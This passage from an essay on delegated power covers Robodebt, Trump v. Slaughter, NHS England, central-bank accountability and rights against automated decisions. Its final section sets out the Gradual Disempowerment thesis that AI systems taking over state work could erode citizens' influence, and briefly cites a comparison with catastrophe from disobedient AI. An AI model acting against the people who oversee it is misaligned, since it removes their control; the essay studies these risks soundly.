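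Scandals also tend to involve errors that the people affected can see. A false debt arrives as a letter, and a student can compare an official grade with a teacher's estimate. People may never notice an error that lowers their benefit by A$20 a fortnight or leaves them off a list for extra care. Robodebt lasted more than four years even though it sent letters to hundreds of thousands of people, and a similar error that underpaid the same people without notifying them could have lasted much longer.

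## When elected governments take delegated powers back

Governments abandoned Robodebt and the A-level formula because both had visibly failed. But governments also take power back from institutions that have done roughly what their founders intended. Repoliticization, the return of a decision to public dispute or elected control, has recently happened to American regulators and the body that ran England's health service.

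### Delegation as insurance

The economist Gabriele Gratton and the political scientist Jacob Edenhofer have modelled why majorities give power to experts and later want it back. UNSW BusinessThink's *The democracy seesaw* summarises their working paper. A majority that makes policy itself gets what it wants now, but may get nothing after it loses an election. Experts give it less now but still consider its interests when it is out of power, so delegating to them works like insurance.

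Suppose there are two groups, A and B. Under majority rule, the group in power gets 10 from policy and the other gets 0. Experts choose the policy with the highest total, which gives one group 9 and the other 7. The group in power decides who will make policy for the next two periods. If it chooses majority rule, it gets 10 now and has a chance *q* of still being in power to get 10 again:

value of majority rule = 10 + 10*q*

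If the group has an even chance of keeping power, majority rule is worth 15 to it.

| | A's total under experts | B's total under experts | Result when majority rule is worth 15 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experts favour A, then B | 9 + 7 = 16 | 7 + 9 = 16 | Either group would delegate |
| Experts favour A both times | 9 + 9 = 18 | 7 + 7 = 14 | A delegates, B takes power back |

Delegation is stable in the first row because both groups do better with experts, whoever is in power. In the second row, the country switches between experts and majority rule each time power changes hands. If majorities are very secure, neither group delegates. For example, when the majority has a 90 per cent chance of keeping power, majority rule is worth 19, more than either group would get from experts.

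The example assumes that the first decision binds for both periods. If the second government could cancel it freely, it would always do so, because 10 is better than 9. Delegation therefore lasts only if it is hard to reverse, or if each group fears that its rivals would also rule without experts when their turn came.

Germany's "debt brake" partly fits the model. In 2009 Social Democrats and Christian Democrats both supported this constitutional rule, which limits federal borrowing to 0.35 per cent of national income. In late 2023 the Constitutional Court interpreted it strictly and wrecked the budget of a government led by Social Democrats, who then pressed for reform. They had reason to think that the rule would keep favouring people who wanted less spending. But in March 2025 the Christian Democrats, who had just won an election promising to keep the rule, helped to loosen it for defence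 spending. Their priorities had changed, which the simple version of the model does not allow for.

### Can experts fail by succeeding?

In the second row of the table, experts produce a total of 32 over the two periods, compared with 20 under majority rule, but B still removes them. Gratton and Edenhofer conclude that technocratic democracies can be "victims of their own success", since the policy that is best overall may be worse for those now in power.

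This conclusion assumes that experts maximise welfare. Real experts have narrower tasks, such as a central bank's mandate for price stability, and they can make mistakes. Even the total of 32 involves a political judgement, because someone has to decide how much a gain to a saver is worth compared with a loss to a borrower. If the experts had got this wrong, B would be correcting a failure, but the reversal would look the same. So although the model explains why successful delegation might collapse, we can't infer from a collapse that the delegation was successful.

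Gratton and Edenhofer also warn that stronger checks on governments can backfire by turning stable delegation into repeated switching, with a small risk of democratic breakdown each time. This may be because a group that expects checks to protect it in opposition has less need for insurance, so it is readier to remove experts who favour its rivals.

### Populism and central banks

Populists have reason to object to central banks, which are unelected and sometimes have to make unpopular decisions. Scheurer, Sturm and de Haan tested whether populism weakens central banks' independence, using yearly data for around 60 countries from 1996 to 2018. They measured populism by the rhetoric of political parties and legal independence by two indexes.

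When populism rose within a country, its central bank's legal independence tended to fall, by about 4.6 percentage points on one index and 11.7 on the other. The gap between these estimates makes the size of the effect uncertain. Countries where populist rhetoric had always been common did not typically have less independent central banks than countries where it was rare. This suggests that a change in who holds power matters more than a country's lasting political culture, much as in Gratton and Edenhofer's model. An economic crisis could also cause both the rise in populism and the loss of independence, although the estimates control for government debt and exchange rates, among other things.

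Scheurer and colleagues found that populist governments were no more likely than others to replace a central bank governor early. They suggest that populists may avoid dismissals because these alarm investors, and may not need them because, according to earlier research, central banks often give way to pressure. Their data end in 2018, before Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, dismissed three governors between July 2019 and March 2021.

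This is consistent with the worldwide rise in legal independence that Romelli found. Populism rises in only some countries at any time, and reforms elsewhere can outweigh the losses of independence there. A worldwide average also gives a new law in a small economy the same weight as an attack on the Federal Reserve, which affects borrowers everywhere.

Taking control of monetary policy seems to raise inflation. Research cited by UNSW BusinessThink found that inflation rose by almost ten percentage points on average in the five years after populists won an election. Populists also spend more freely in some countries and often win during crises, so interference with central banks cannot account for the whole increase.

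### Trump v. Slaughter

The largest recent reversal came from a court. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces competition and consumer law. Congress gave it five commissioners with seven-year terms, no more than three from one party, and allowed presidents to remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 President Donald Trump fired the two remaining Democrats without citing any of these grounds. He told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued.

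Precedent favored Slaughter. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously ruled that Franklin Roosevelt could not fire an FTC commissioner for political reasons. It reasoned that the FTC assisted Congress and the courts and exercised no executive power. Congress later gave similar protection to the heads of dozens of agencies. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor* by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026.

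Chief Justice John Roberts based the majority opinion on a chain of delegation:

1. The Constitution gives executive power to one president.
2. The president cannot carry out the laws alone, so officials do it on the president's behalf.
3. These officials answer to the president only if the president can remove them at will.
4. The president answers to the people.

When the president cannot remove an official, this chain breaks and voters no longer know "whom to blame—and whom to fire". Roberts easily showed that the FTC now exercises executive power. It enforces about 80 statutes, writes binding rules, judges some cases itself and sues companies for billions of dollars. He also denied that independence takes an agency out of politics, arguing that an agency free of the president often becomes more obedient to Congress.

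Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, agreed that accountability was valuable but did not think it should override stability and impartiality. Congress and presidents had balanced these aims since 1887, when they created a railway regulator with similar protection against removal. Presidents could already influence the FTC by choosing its chair, shaping its budget and removing commissioners for misconduct, and its priorities had shifted with each recent administration. She also argued that letting presidents remove commissioners at will defeats the other safeguards, because a limit on how many commissioners can come from one party achieves little if the president can fire everyone from the other party.

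Her strongest point is that Congress wrote these protections and more than a dozen presidents accepted them, so the Court took an option away from the voters' elected representatives.

Roberts is right that voters find it harder to assign blame when responsibility is divided, and delegation can help politicians for that reason. But a presidential election is a crude way to judge a trade commission. Each voter has one vote every four years on everything the president does, and a president in a second term cannot stand again, so voters can punish only the president's party.

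### Why the Federal Reserve kept its protection

The U.S. Supreme Court reached the opposite result the same day in *Trump v. Cook* (2026). In August 2025, Trump had tried to remove Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, over allegations that she had committed mortgage fraud before taking office. A president can remove governors only "for cause". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), the government accepted that this protection was constitutional but argued that courts could not review a president's view of what counts as cause.

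The Court rejected this by five votes to four. It held that the alleged misconduct must be serious and that a governor is entitled to notice and a chance to respond, perhaps only in writing. Cook could stay in office while her case continued. The Court did not decide whether Trump could eventually remove her.

The Court did decide that the protection itself was constitutional. Roberts compared the Fed with the First and Second Banks of the United States, which Congress chartered in 1791 and 1816. Private shareholders chose all the directors of the First Bank, and presidents could remove only 5 of the Second Bank's 25. He concluded that the founders had wanted to keep politics out of monetary policy. Just Security disputes this history, arguing that the early Bank had no influence over the government's monetary policy, which Congress almost entirely controlled.

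Only Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh were in the majority in both cases, and the two rulings are hard to reconcile. The Fed also supervises banks and can seek penalties of up to $1 million a day, which looks like the kind of executive power that the FTC lost its independence for having. Jones Day's *SCOTUS* notes that the Court barred Congress from giving the Fed new regulatory powers with little connection to monetary policy. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who dissented, asked whether all of the Fed's existing powers were connected closely enough. Economists have a better reason for treating the Fed differently, since politicians are tempted to break promises about inflation, but that is an argument about good policy rather than what the Constitution allows.

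The protection may also be weaker than it looks. Axios' *The Fed's independence is still on the line* (2026) points out that a future president could find a minor pretext, hold a hearing run by loyal officials and remove a governor over policy anyway.

### The abolition of NHS England

Non-populist governments also take powers back. In March 2025 Keir Starmer, the Labour prime minister, announced that he would abolish NHS England, the arm's-length body that ran the health service, and bring the service's management "back into democratic control". A Conservative-led government had set up NHS England through a 2012 law, partly to protect the health service from interference by ministers.

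Abolishing NHS England is a smaller change than it sounds, because ministers had never really given up control of it. Jeremy Hunt, health secretary from 2012 to 2018, met its leaders regularly to discuss hospital performance, and a 2022 law gave his successors a general power to direct it. Starmer also wanted to save money, since the health department and NHS England did some of the same work. The government planned to merge the two within about two years and cut around half of their staff. By the end of 2025 it had agreed how to pay for redundancies, but NHS England still existed in law because abolishing it requires an Act of Parliament.

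Voters already blamed ministers for long waits, so ministers may have decided that they might as well take back NHS England's powers. A government that cared only about avoiding blame would have kept NHS England, given how unhappy the public was with the health service. In the 2024 British Social Attitudes survey, just 21 per cent of people were satisfied with it, the lowest share since the survey first included the question in 1983.

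### Who gains the power

In Britain, the health secretary gains most from the abolition of NHS England. Parliament also gains something, since a minister who runs the service directly cannot refer MPs' questions to someone else. But a government with a large majority can usually withstand those questions, and patients get no new way to influence decisions between elections.

In the United States, the president gains power at the expense of Congress. Justice Neil Gorsuch voted with the majority in *Slaughter* but warned that independent agencies also write rules with the force of law and judge disputes. The president now controls those powers across many agencies at once. A company out of favour with the president might survive an investigation by one regulator and then face a hostile rule from another.

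Congress cannot easily take these powers back. It delegated them by simple majorities, but a president would probably veto a bill to reclaim them. If everyone votes, overriding the veto takes 290 of the 435 members of the House of Representatives instead of 218, and 67 of the 100 senators instead of 51. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists subtler options, such as requiring a minimum number of commissioners before an agency can act. Most of these also need legislation. The Senate does not need a new law to refuse to confirm a president's nominees, but refusing may leave an agency unable to work.

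Gorsuch would prefer the courts to limit how much power Congress can delegate in the first place. That might return some lawmaking to elected representatives, but unelected judges would decide how much.

The Court did not rule on lower-ranking officials, but Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, thinks the decision could give Trump direct control over virtually all federal employees, ABA Journal reports. The administration had already moved to weaken job protection for tens of thousands of posts.

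There is hardly any evidence on whether people trust government more or participate more in politics after politicians take powers back. The American rulings are too recent to have shown any effect. The August 2024 experiment on the Fed suggests that people may like a reversal less once they learn who gains the power.

An older British reform offers some evidence on turnout. In 2012 the government replaced the appointed authorities that oversaw most police forces in England and Wales with directly elected police and crime commissioners. Only about 15 per cent of the electorate voted in the first elections, held in November with little publicity. Turnout was higher in later elections, partly because they were held on the same day as local elections, but many people still did not know who their commissioner was. In November 2025 the government announced that it would abolish the commissioners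 in 2028 and give their powers to mayors and council leaders.

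## Keeping delegated bodies and automated systems answerable

Politicians can make a body answer for how it uses a delegated power without taking the power back. Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, a court or an auditor. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Consequences must be possible, but they can be informal, such as a ruined reputation, and someone other than the forum may impose them, as when parliament acts on an ombudsman's report. A body that only publishes its data is transparent but not accountable, because nobody in particular has to examine the data. Consultation does not count as accountability either, because it happens before the decision.

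Independent bodies are hard to hold accountable. People who give an agent more freedom to act normally check its results more closely. Gilardi (2007), in *The Same, But Different*, points out that politicians who create independent authorities deliberately weaken both their control over what the body does and their checks on its results, to make their promises credible. Any accountability must therefore have consequences for the body without becoming a way to give it orders.

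### Mandates and appointments

A narrow mandate gives whoever oversees a delegated body a standard to judge it by. MPs can ask why inflation is 3.8 per cent when the target is 2, but they would struggle to judge a central bank that had been told only to do what was best for the country.

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, set out conditions for delegating to an independent agency in *Unelected Power* (2018). A legislature should do so only if:

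- it can state the goal clearly enough to monitor progress;
- society's preferences about the goal are fairly settled;
- elected politicians would find it hard to keep a promise to pursue the goal;
- there is good reason to think the agency's tools will work;
- the agency will not have to make big choices about values or about who gains and who loses.

He adds that the legislature must be able to oversee the agency, and that public esteem should give the agency's leaders a reason to do the job well. He also wants legislatures to decide in advance what happens when an emergency takes an agency to the limits of its powers.

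Critics object that nobody can meet Tucker's condition about values. In early 2026 war in the Middle East pushed up oil prices, and British inflation rose to 3.3 per cent. Higher interest rates might have brought inflation down sooner, but with more unemployment. The Monetary Policy Committee's instructions allow it to accept a temporary rise in inflation to avoid "undesirable volatility in output", so its unelected members decide how much unemployment is too much. Tucker can reply that he rules out only big choices, and that elected politicians have already put price stability first. That reply is reasonable for an ordinary rate decision, but less so for bond purchases large enough to enrich people who own assets. His test is more useful for ruling out unsuitable tasks, such as setting income tax, than for proving that a mandate is free of politics.

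Governments can also influence a body by choosing its members, and legislatures have tried to check those choices. The House of Commons Treasury Committee questions new members of the Monetary Policy Committee but cannot veto them. In 2000 it opposed the economist Christopher Allsopp, but Gordon Brown appointed him anyway. In 2012 the European Parliament voted against Yves Mersch for the European Central Bank's board because every member would be a man, but he still joined the board.

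MPs had more effect in 2017, when Charlotte Hogg, a new deputy governor, resigned after the Treasury Committee reported that she fell short of the standards for the job. She had failed to tell the Bank that her brother worked in strategy at Barclays, which it regulated, and had given the Committee inaccurate evidence about this. The case had all of Bovens's elements of accountability, although MPs had no power to dismiss her and the issue was her conduct rather than a decision on interest rates.

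### Published reasons and open letters

Publishing what officials say can change how they behave. In 1993 members of the US Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee learned that staff had kept transcripts of their meetings, and the Fed soon agreed to publish these after five years. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat compared the meetings before and after. Less experienced members came better prepared and used more figures when discussing the economy, but they were also more willing to go along with others when discussing policy. The researchers concluded that the better preparation probably mattered more than the increased conformity.

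If inflation is more than one percentage point from the Bank of England's target in either direction, the Governor must write to the Chancellor, and must write again if it is still that far away three months later, as Financial News' *Healey confirms 2% inflation target for MPC* (2026) explains. In 1998 the economist Charlie Bean estimated that inflation would be far enough from the target to require a letter 40 to 60 per cent of the time. But the Bank told MPs that the first letter took ten years to come, according to Financial News' *Bank of England tells MPs annual remit setting is atypical* (2026). Letters have since become common, and the Governor and Chancellor exchanged at least five between June 2025 and September 2026.

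The exchange of 30 April 2026 was typical. Bailey (2026), the Governor, explained over four pages that higher fuel prices were the main reason inflation had risen further than expected. Services prices, rising by 4.5 per cent a year, also contributed to the overshoot. He expected inflation to rise further later in the year. The Committee had voted to keep the interest rate at 3.75 per cent.

Rachel Reeves, then Chancellor, replied the same day in HM Treasury's *CPI inflation* (2026). She asked no questions about the decision and expressed full support for the Committee's independence. She spent much of the letter on the government's own measures, such as freezing rail fares, and ended by thanking the Committee for its work.

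The letters provide a good explanation by Bovens's test, but hardly any questioning and no visible consequences. The Committee had made its decision before Bailey wrote. A Chancellor is also badly placed to criticise the Bank, because criticism could look like an instruction. The letters may still influence the Committee if members dislike justifying a miss, but that is hard to measure. Their clearest use is to give MPs and journalists something specific to ask about.

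### What happens when politicians ask questions

MPs can press the Monetary Policy Committee harder than a Chancellor can. In February 2026 the Governor and three other members of the committee appeared before the Treasury Committee, whose transcript, *Oral evidence* (2026), lists 50 numbered questions. Monetary Policy Committee members have to defend their own votes. Greene (2026), an external member, told MPs that the answers in her written questionnaire were entirely her own, which she considered vital because she was individually accountable to them.

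In a similar arrangement called the Monetary Dialogue, the president of the European Central Bank appears before a committee of the European Parliament four times a year. Kreppel and Tomasi, in *You talking to me?*, note that members' questions are supposed to concern the bank's tasks, but the subjects they raise depend partly on economic conditions in their own countries. Text analysis of more than 1,900 speeches from hearings between 1999 and 2019 also suggests that party ideology influences how members discuss monetary policy. These influences may make the hearings less focused, but they bring disagreement about values into a discussion that might otherwise be purely technical.

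There is little sign that the dialogue changes interest rates. Research on the euro crisis, based partly on financial market reactions, found that the dialogue had at most a small effect on how well monetary policy worked. The dialogue was more valuable as a way of making the bank explain itself. In 2015 the bank began publishing accounts of its policy meetings, which members of the European Parliament had long wanted, though others had pressed for this too. The accounts still do not record individual votes.

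The Parliament can criticise the bank in an annual resolution, but it cannot dismiss the president or change the bank's objectives, which are set by treaty. British MPs cannot dismiss Committee members either, but Parliament can change the law they work under. So even if both hearings went equally well, the British one would carry a more credible threat.

### Courts and legislatures

Courts can impose firmer consequences, but they mostly judge whether a decision was lawful, not whether it was wise. In May 2020 Germany's Constitutional Court ruled that the European Central Bank (ECB) had not shown that it properly weighed the side effects of its bond purchases. Germany's central bank would have to stop taking part after three months unless the ECB did so. The ECB released documents that better explained its decision, the German parliament declared itself satisfied, and the purchases continued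 unchanged.

Legislatures can override a delegated body or rewrite its mandate. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, the US Congress can cancel a new regulation by simple majorities if the president agrees. Congress used this power once in the Act's first 20 years, then 16 times in 2017 and 2018. A president will rarely help cancel the work of their own officials, so the power is useful mainly just after the presidency changes parties.

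The British Parliament has a smaller role in monetary policy than its legal powers suggest. The Chancellor sets the inflation target each year without a vote by MPs. The Bank of England told MPs that this is unusually frequent, since many countries review their central bank's instructions perhaps every five years. In September 2026 the Treasury Committee opened an inquiry into the whole arrangement. Its *Is the framework for Bank of England independence still fit for purpose* (2026) covers, among other things, whether the Bank's leaders are appointed and held to account in the right way.

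### Does accountability lead to better work?

Defenders of delegation often say that an agency should be both independent and accountable. In *Political Independence, Accountability, and the Quality of Regulatory Decision-Making*, Koop and Hanretty tested whether either makes an agency better at its job. They studied competition authorities, which investigate cartels and mergers, in 30 OECD countries between 2005 and 2014.

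They scored each authority's legal independence on 18 points, such as how long its head serves and when a government can dismiss them. They scored political accountability on 11 points, mostly duties to send plans, budgets and reports to ministers or parliament. To measure quality, they used the yearly ratings of *Global Competition Review*, a trade publication that gives authorities up to five stars. Its editors combine their own judgement with a survey of lawyers, economists and others who deal with the authorities.

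| Change to an otherwise average authority | Chance of four stars or more |
| --- | --- |
| None | 20% |
| Independence raised to the top fifth | Just over 40% |
| Accountability raised to the top fifth | 11.6% |

The benefit of independence was statistically significant in every main model, but the apparent harm from accountability was not, so it is safer to conclude that accountability brought no improvement. Accountability also did not significantly increase the benefit of independence.

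An authority can earn a high rating without much legal independence. Germany's Federal Cartel Office had one of the lowest scores for independence but earned four stars and later five, while Mexico's authority, the most independent in the data, earned three. The ratings come largely from people who represent companies, and they may value predictability more than voters do.

The finding on accountability is narrow, since most of the 11 points concern routine paperwork, which covers only the explaining part of Bovens's definition. The study did not measure how searching the questions were or whether anything happened after a bad report. Companies in all 30 countries could also challenge decisions in court, so the study could not test what happens without that check. The finding gives parliaments a good reason to demand fewer standard reports, but not to stop asking questions.

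Quality is also different from democratic control, since an authority could investigate mergers very well under a policy that most voters oppose. Koop and Hanretty themselves argue that political accountability may be worth having even if it makes the work somewhat worse, because it keeps a link between citizens and policymakers.

The benefits of independence may not extend to every country either. Jordana and Rosas (2014), in *Making regulatory agencies independent is not always a recipe for better decision-making*, studied banking regulators in 81 countries. Independence helped prevent banking crises where one party or a president held most of the power, but had no effect where power was divided. They suggest that a regulator that feels completely safe may make less effort. If so, possible consequences may improve an agency's work even if routine reporting does not.

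### Rights against automated decisions

MPs cannot question software, so they have to find a responsible person among the ministers, officials, designers and suppliers. This is an extreme case of what Bovens calls the problem of many hands. European law partly avoids the problem by giving rights to the person affected.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. The last exception matters most for governments, since a parliament can allow a fully automated benefits system as long as the law includes suitable safeguards.

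Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it seemed that an agency could avoid it by having an official approve whatever the computer suggested. The EU Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores for banks. SCHUFA argued that the banks made the decisions, but the Court ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a fraud score could fall under Article 22 if officials nearly always follow it, which matters because human review is often weak.

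In February 2025 the Court decided how much explanation people can demand of automated decisions. An Austrian phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that she was entitled to a clear account of how Dun & Bradstreet had used her data to reach the result. Giving her a complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the information to a court or regulator, which decides what the person may see.

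These rights help people contest decisions about themselves, but they don't entitle anyone to a different fraud threshold, and using them takes time and often a lawyer. Regulators can act without waiting for individuals to sue. The Dutch data protection authority fined the tax office €2.75 million in 2021 over its use of nationality data in the childcare benefits scandal, but the fine moved taxpayers' money from one part of the state to another.

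Lawsuits under human rights law have sometimes ended an automated policy for everyone. In 2020 a court in The Hague struck down the legal basis for SyRI, a Dutch system that combined government data to find people at risk of committing benefit fraud. The court ruled that the system was too opaque to justify its intrusion into private life. The government did not appeal, so the ruling stood.

### Impact assessments and registers

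Under the EU's AI Act, a public body must assess how a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights before using it, for instance to decide who qualifies for benefits. The body must describe who may be affected, what could go wrong, how people will oversee the system and where those affected can complain. It then reports the results to a regulator.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU technology law, postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products such as lifts and medical devices, the rules on high-risk systems apply from 2 August 2028. Public authorities have until August 2030 to bring older systems into line, and it is too early to say how well agencies comply.

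Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has applied to federal departments since 2019. A department answers a questionnaire about its system, and the answers produce a score out of 100 that places the system at one of four impact levels. At levels three and four, which cover scores above 50, a human must make the final decision. A system at level four also needs approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers.

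A department with good safeguards can take 15 per cent off its score. Suppose a system scores 55:

55 × 0.85 = 46.75

The system drops from level three to level two, and a human no longer has to make the final decision. That may be sensible if the safeguards work, but the department is assessing its own system.

Departments must publish these assessments, but few have appeared. In 2024 researchers led by Joanna Redden listed 303 automated tools that Canadian public bodies had used or considered, while the government had published only about 20 assessments. Many of the tools made no decisions about individuals and did not need an assessment, but the public could not tell which tools were exempt and which departments had ignored the rule. A federal register published in late 2025 lists more than 400 AI systems, which makes such checks easier.

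Other registers have had the same difficulty. Britain made its register compulsory for central government departments in 2024, but it held only 33 records by January 2025, according to the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee. In the same year as the Canadian count, the Netherlands Court of Audit found 433 AI systems in Dutch central government, of which about 5 per cent were in the public register. Agencies had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems. The Dutch auditors did more for accountability than the register did, because they could demand answers from agencies that had published nothing.

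### Who can change the policy?

The table compares what each mechanism does for citizens.

| Mechanism | Informs people | Corrects individual cases | Lets citizens change the policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Letters and hearings | Yes | No | Only by influencing politicians |
| Court challenges | Yes | Yes, if someone sues | Only if the policy is unlawful |
| GDPR rights | Mainly the person affected | Yes | No |
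| Impact assessments | If the agency publishes them | No | No |
| Registers | Yes, if complete | No | No |
| Elections and legislation | Sometimes | Rarely | Yes, if politicians control the choice and voters know about it |

The last column is nearly empty. This gap matters less for a central bank, because an elected government or legislature usually sets the target and parties can campaign to change it. A fraud threshold has no such public target. A claimant may receive a full explanation and win her appeal while the agency's system, working as designed, goes on flagging thousands of honest people.

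Tucker's conditions rule out delegating that threshold to an independent body, because setting it means choosing who is harmed by mistakes. The most direct remedy is to return that choice to politicians and leave the calculations to the software.

Parliament could vote on how many innocent people a fraud detection system may flag for each guilty one, without designing the system itself. In the earlier example of one million claimants, the looser threshold flagged about three innocent people for each guilty one, and the stricter threshold about one. A law that allowed no more than two would rule out the looser threshold. It would not show fraudsters how to avoid detection, because it would not reveal how the system calculates scores. But a vote does not guarantee scrutiny. British ministers already need MPs' approval for many detailed regulations, and the House of Commons last rejected one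 in 1979.

**Expiry dates.** A law could authorise an automated system for a fixed period, for example four years. Supporters would then need a majority to renew it, instead of opponents needing one to abolish it. In the United States, Congress could end a system by not renewing it, which a president could not veto. MoneyAge's *‘Reforms are vital’ to BoE performance, Economic Affairs Committee says* reports that a House of Lords committee has proposed a milder measure for the Bank of England, a parliamentary review of its remit and operations every five years. From 1976, most American states adopted "sunset" laws that closed agencies unless legislators renewed them, but about a dozen later repealed or suspended these laws, partly because the reviews took so much work. Expiry dates are therefore best kept for systems that can do serious harm.

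**Retained human capacity.** Parliament can refuse to renew an automated system only if someone else can do the work. An agency could have trained staff decide a random 2 per cent of claims without seeing the computer's answer. With one million claims a year at half an hour each, that would take 10,000 hours, or about six full-time staff. Comparing their decisions with the software's would also reveal mistakes that claimants never notice, such as small underpayments. Deciding every claim by hand would take more than 300 staff, but the six could train the others and tell parliament whether the software was working.

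All these proposals rely on elected representatives. In Switzerland, citizens can intervene directly by collecting 50,000 signatures to force a referendum on a new federal law. In 2021 voters used such a referendum to reject a law on electronic identity cards, largely because private companies would have issued them. The government rewrote the law so that the state would issue the cards, and in 2025 voters accepted it by 50.4 per cent to 49.6. Voters could decide who would issue the cards because the law specified the issuer, instead of leaving that choice to a contract or a software setting.

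## Whether voting keeps its influence when AI systems govern

Swiss voters could stop the identity-card law because their government needed their consent and had to obey the result. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a future in which people keep rights like this but can change very little by using them. In that future, AI systems take over the work that people now do for the state, and the state gradually loses its reasons to do what people want, even though nobody abolishes elections or stages a coup.

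### The argument

The part of the argument about government goes roughly like this:

1. States respond to citizens partly because they need citizens' work, taxes and military service.
2. AI reduces that need.
3. Governments hand decisions to AI systems that neither citizens nor officials can follow.
4. Elections, courts and legal rights stay in place.
5. Citizens' influence therefore falls, although nobody has formally taken anything away from them.

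The argument holds even if every AI system does what its operators ask. Competition could still push governments to rely on AI more, because a state that keeps slower human officials may fall behind its rivals. In the milder version, people enjoy less crime and better public services but have no real say over them. In the worst version, they cannot secure food or land, and Kulveit and colleagues think humanity could die out.

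### Do states listen because they need people?

Kulveit and colleagues rely here on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive partly because rulers needed taxes and soldiers. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and a co-author of the paper, put the point this way to the interviewer Rob Wiblin in August 2025: "Life can only get so bad when you're needed."

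The closest thing to a test is the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and needs little tax from its citizens. Many such states are autocracies, but researchers disagree about whether oil is the reason. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over time and reported in 2011 that growing oil income did not make them less democratic. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that oil income had hindered democracy since the 1970s, when many governments took control of their oil industries. Norway found oil in 1969 and remained a democracy, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a windfall if they predate it.

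Pensioners are another difficulty for the argument. Most no longer work or serve in the army, yet governments in rich countries treat them fairly generously, largely because they vote. Votes evidently have some influence of their own. But Norway still needs nurses and police officers, and pensioners have working children who expect pensions too. No state has ever managed without its people, so we cannot tell from history whether votes alone would be enough.

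### A richer state with less need of workers

Suppose an economy produces 100, of which workers earn 60 and owners of capital earn 40. The government taxes all income at 30 per cent. AI then doubles output to 200 but cuts workers' earnings to 30.

| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tax from work | 18 | 9 |
| Tax from capital | 12 | 51 |
| Share of tax from work | 60% | 15% |

In this forecast, the government would have twice as much revenue and would lose much less of it in a general strike. When Kulveit and colleagues wrote, however, labour's share of American national income had stayed near 60 per cent for over a century.

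Soldiers and police officers also limit governments, because they can refuse orders. In December 1989 the Romanian army stopped firing on protesters and sided with them, and Nicolae Ceaușescu lost power the same day. A government with automated weapons and surveillance would depend on fewer people who could refuse.

The extra revenue could also make elections more useful. Governing parties break some promises because they lack money or staff. A party could more easily keep a promise to halve the wait for disability benefits if software could assess claims cheaply. But cheaper administration would not help with promises that competition from other countries makes hard to keep. Duvenaud expects politicians to promise to protect jobs or keep humans in charge, then find that competition leaves them no practical way to do it. Voters would keep electing such candidates and being disappointed. This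 is Mair's argument, except that the pressure on governments comes from foreign rivals using AI rather than from lenders and investors.

### Danaher's threat of algocracy

The philosopher John Danaher had already worried in 2016 about public decisions that people cannot follow. Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, uses "algocracy" for a system of government in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions and so limit how people can take part. He separates the worry that governments collect data secretly from the worry that nobody can understand what the algorithms do with it. Better privacy law could help with secrecy but would leave the decisions just as hard to understand. His argument about understanding is short:

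1. A legitimate way of making public decisions must let people take part in it and understand it.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms limits both.
3. Growing reliance on algorithms therefore threatens legitimacy.

Danaher modelled his argument on David Estlund's objection to rule by experts. Estlund thought people should not have to obey experts without reasons they can understand, even if the experts made better decisions. Danaher illustrated how understanding disappears with an Amazon warehouse where software assigns each item to any free space, so a book may sit beside a saucepan. The workers know the purpose is to save space, but they cannot find anything without the computer.

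Danaher thinks citizens need to know more than a system's purpose, such as catching tax evaders, because people whom the state can punish should be able to examine the factors it uses. He is probably right about legitimacy, but voters can have influence without understanding how a system works. Someone who knows nothing about a central bank's forecasting models can still see that prices have risen by 9 per cent and vote against the government. Voters can do this only when they can see the results and know whom to hold responsible, so incomprehensible systems are most dangerous to elections when the systems' mistakes are also invisible.

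Danaher does not want governments simply to abandon algorithms, since algorithms can find tax evasion that officials miss and may be less biased than people. He doubts that human review alone would solve the problem.

AI could also help people follow what governments do. In 2016 Brazilian volunteers began building Rosie, a program that flags suspicious expense claims by members of congress, and today's language models can summarise a long bill in seconds. Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest AI delegates that would argue for people's interests. But Rosie could not make anyone repay the money, and a government usually has better data about itself than its critics do. Monitoring is therefore most useful where voters, courts or journalists can already hold officials accountable for what it uncovers.

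### Who would lose power?

Tom Davidson, who studies the risks of advanced AI, objects that the people in charge would stay in charge. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), he argues that presidents and company heads who control obedient AI systems would have strong reasons to keep that control, and that truthful AI advisers would warn them if they were losing it. He guesses that a future in which AI is obedient but everyone loses power is about a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power in a few people, or a catastrophe caused by disobedient AI.

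Replying to *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit doubted that formal power would remain real power. British officials, for example, do many things in the name of the King, who decides almost none of them. Another commenter pointed out that British kings resisted losing their power. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, and James II was deposed. If that history is a guide, people in power will notice that they are losing it and fight back.

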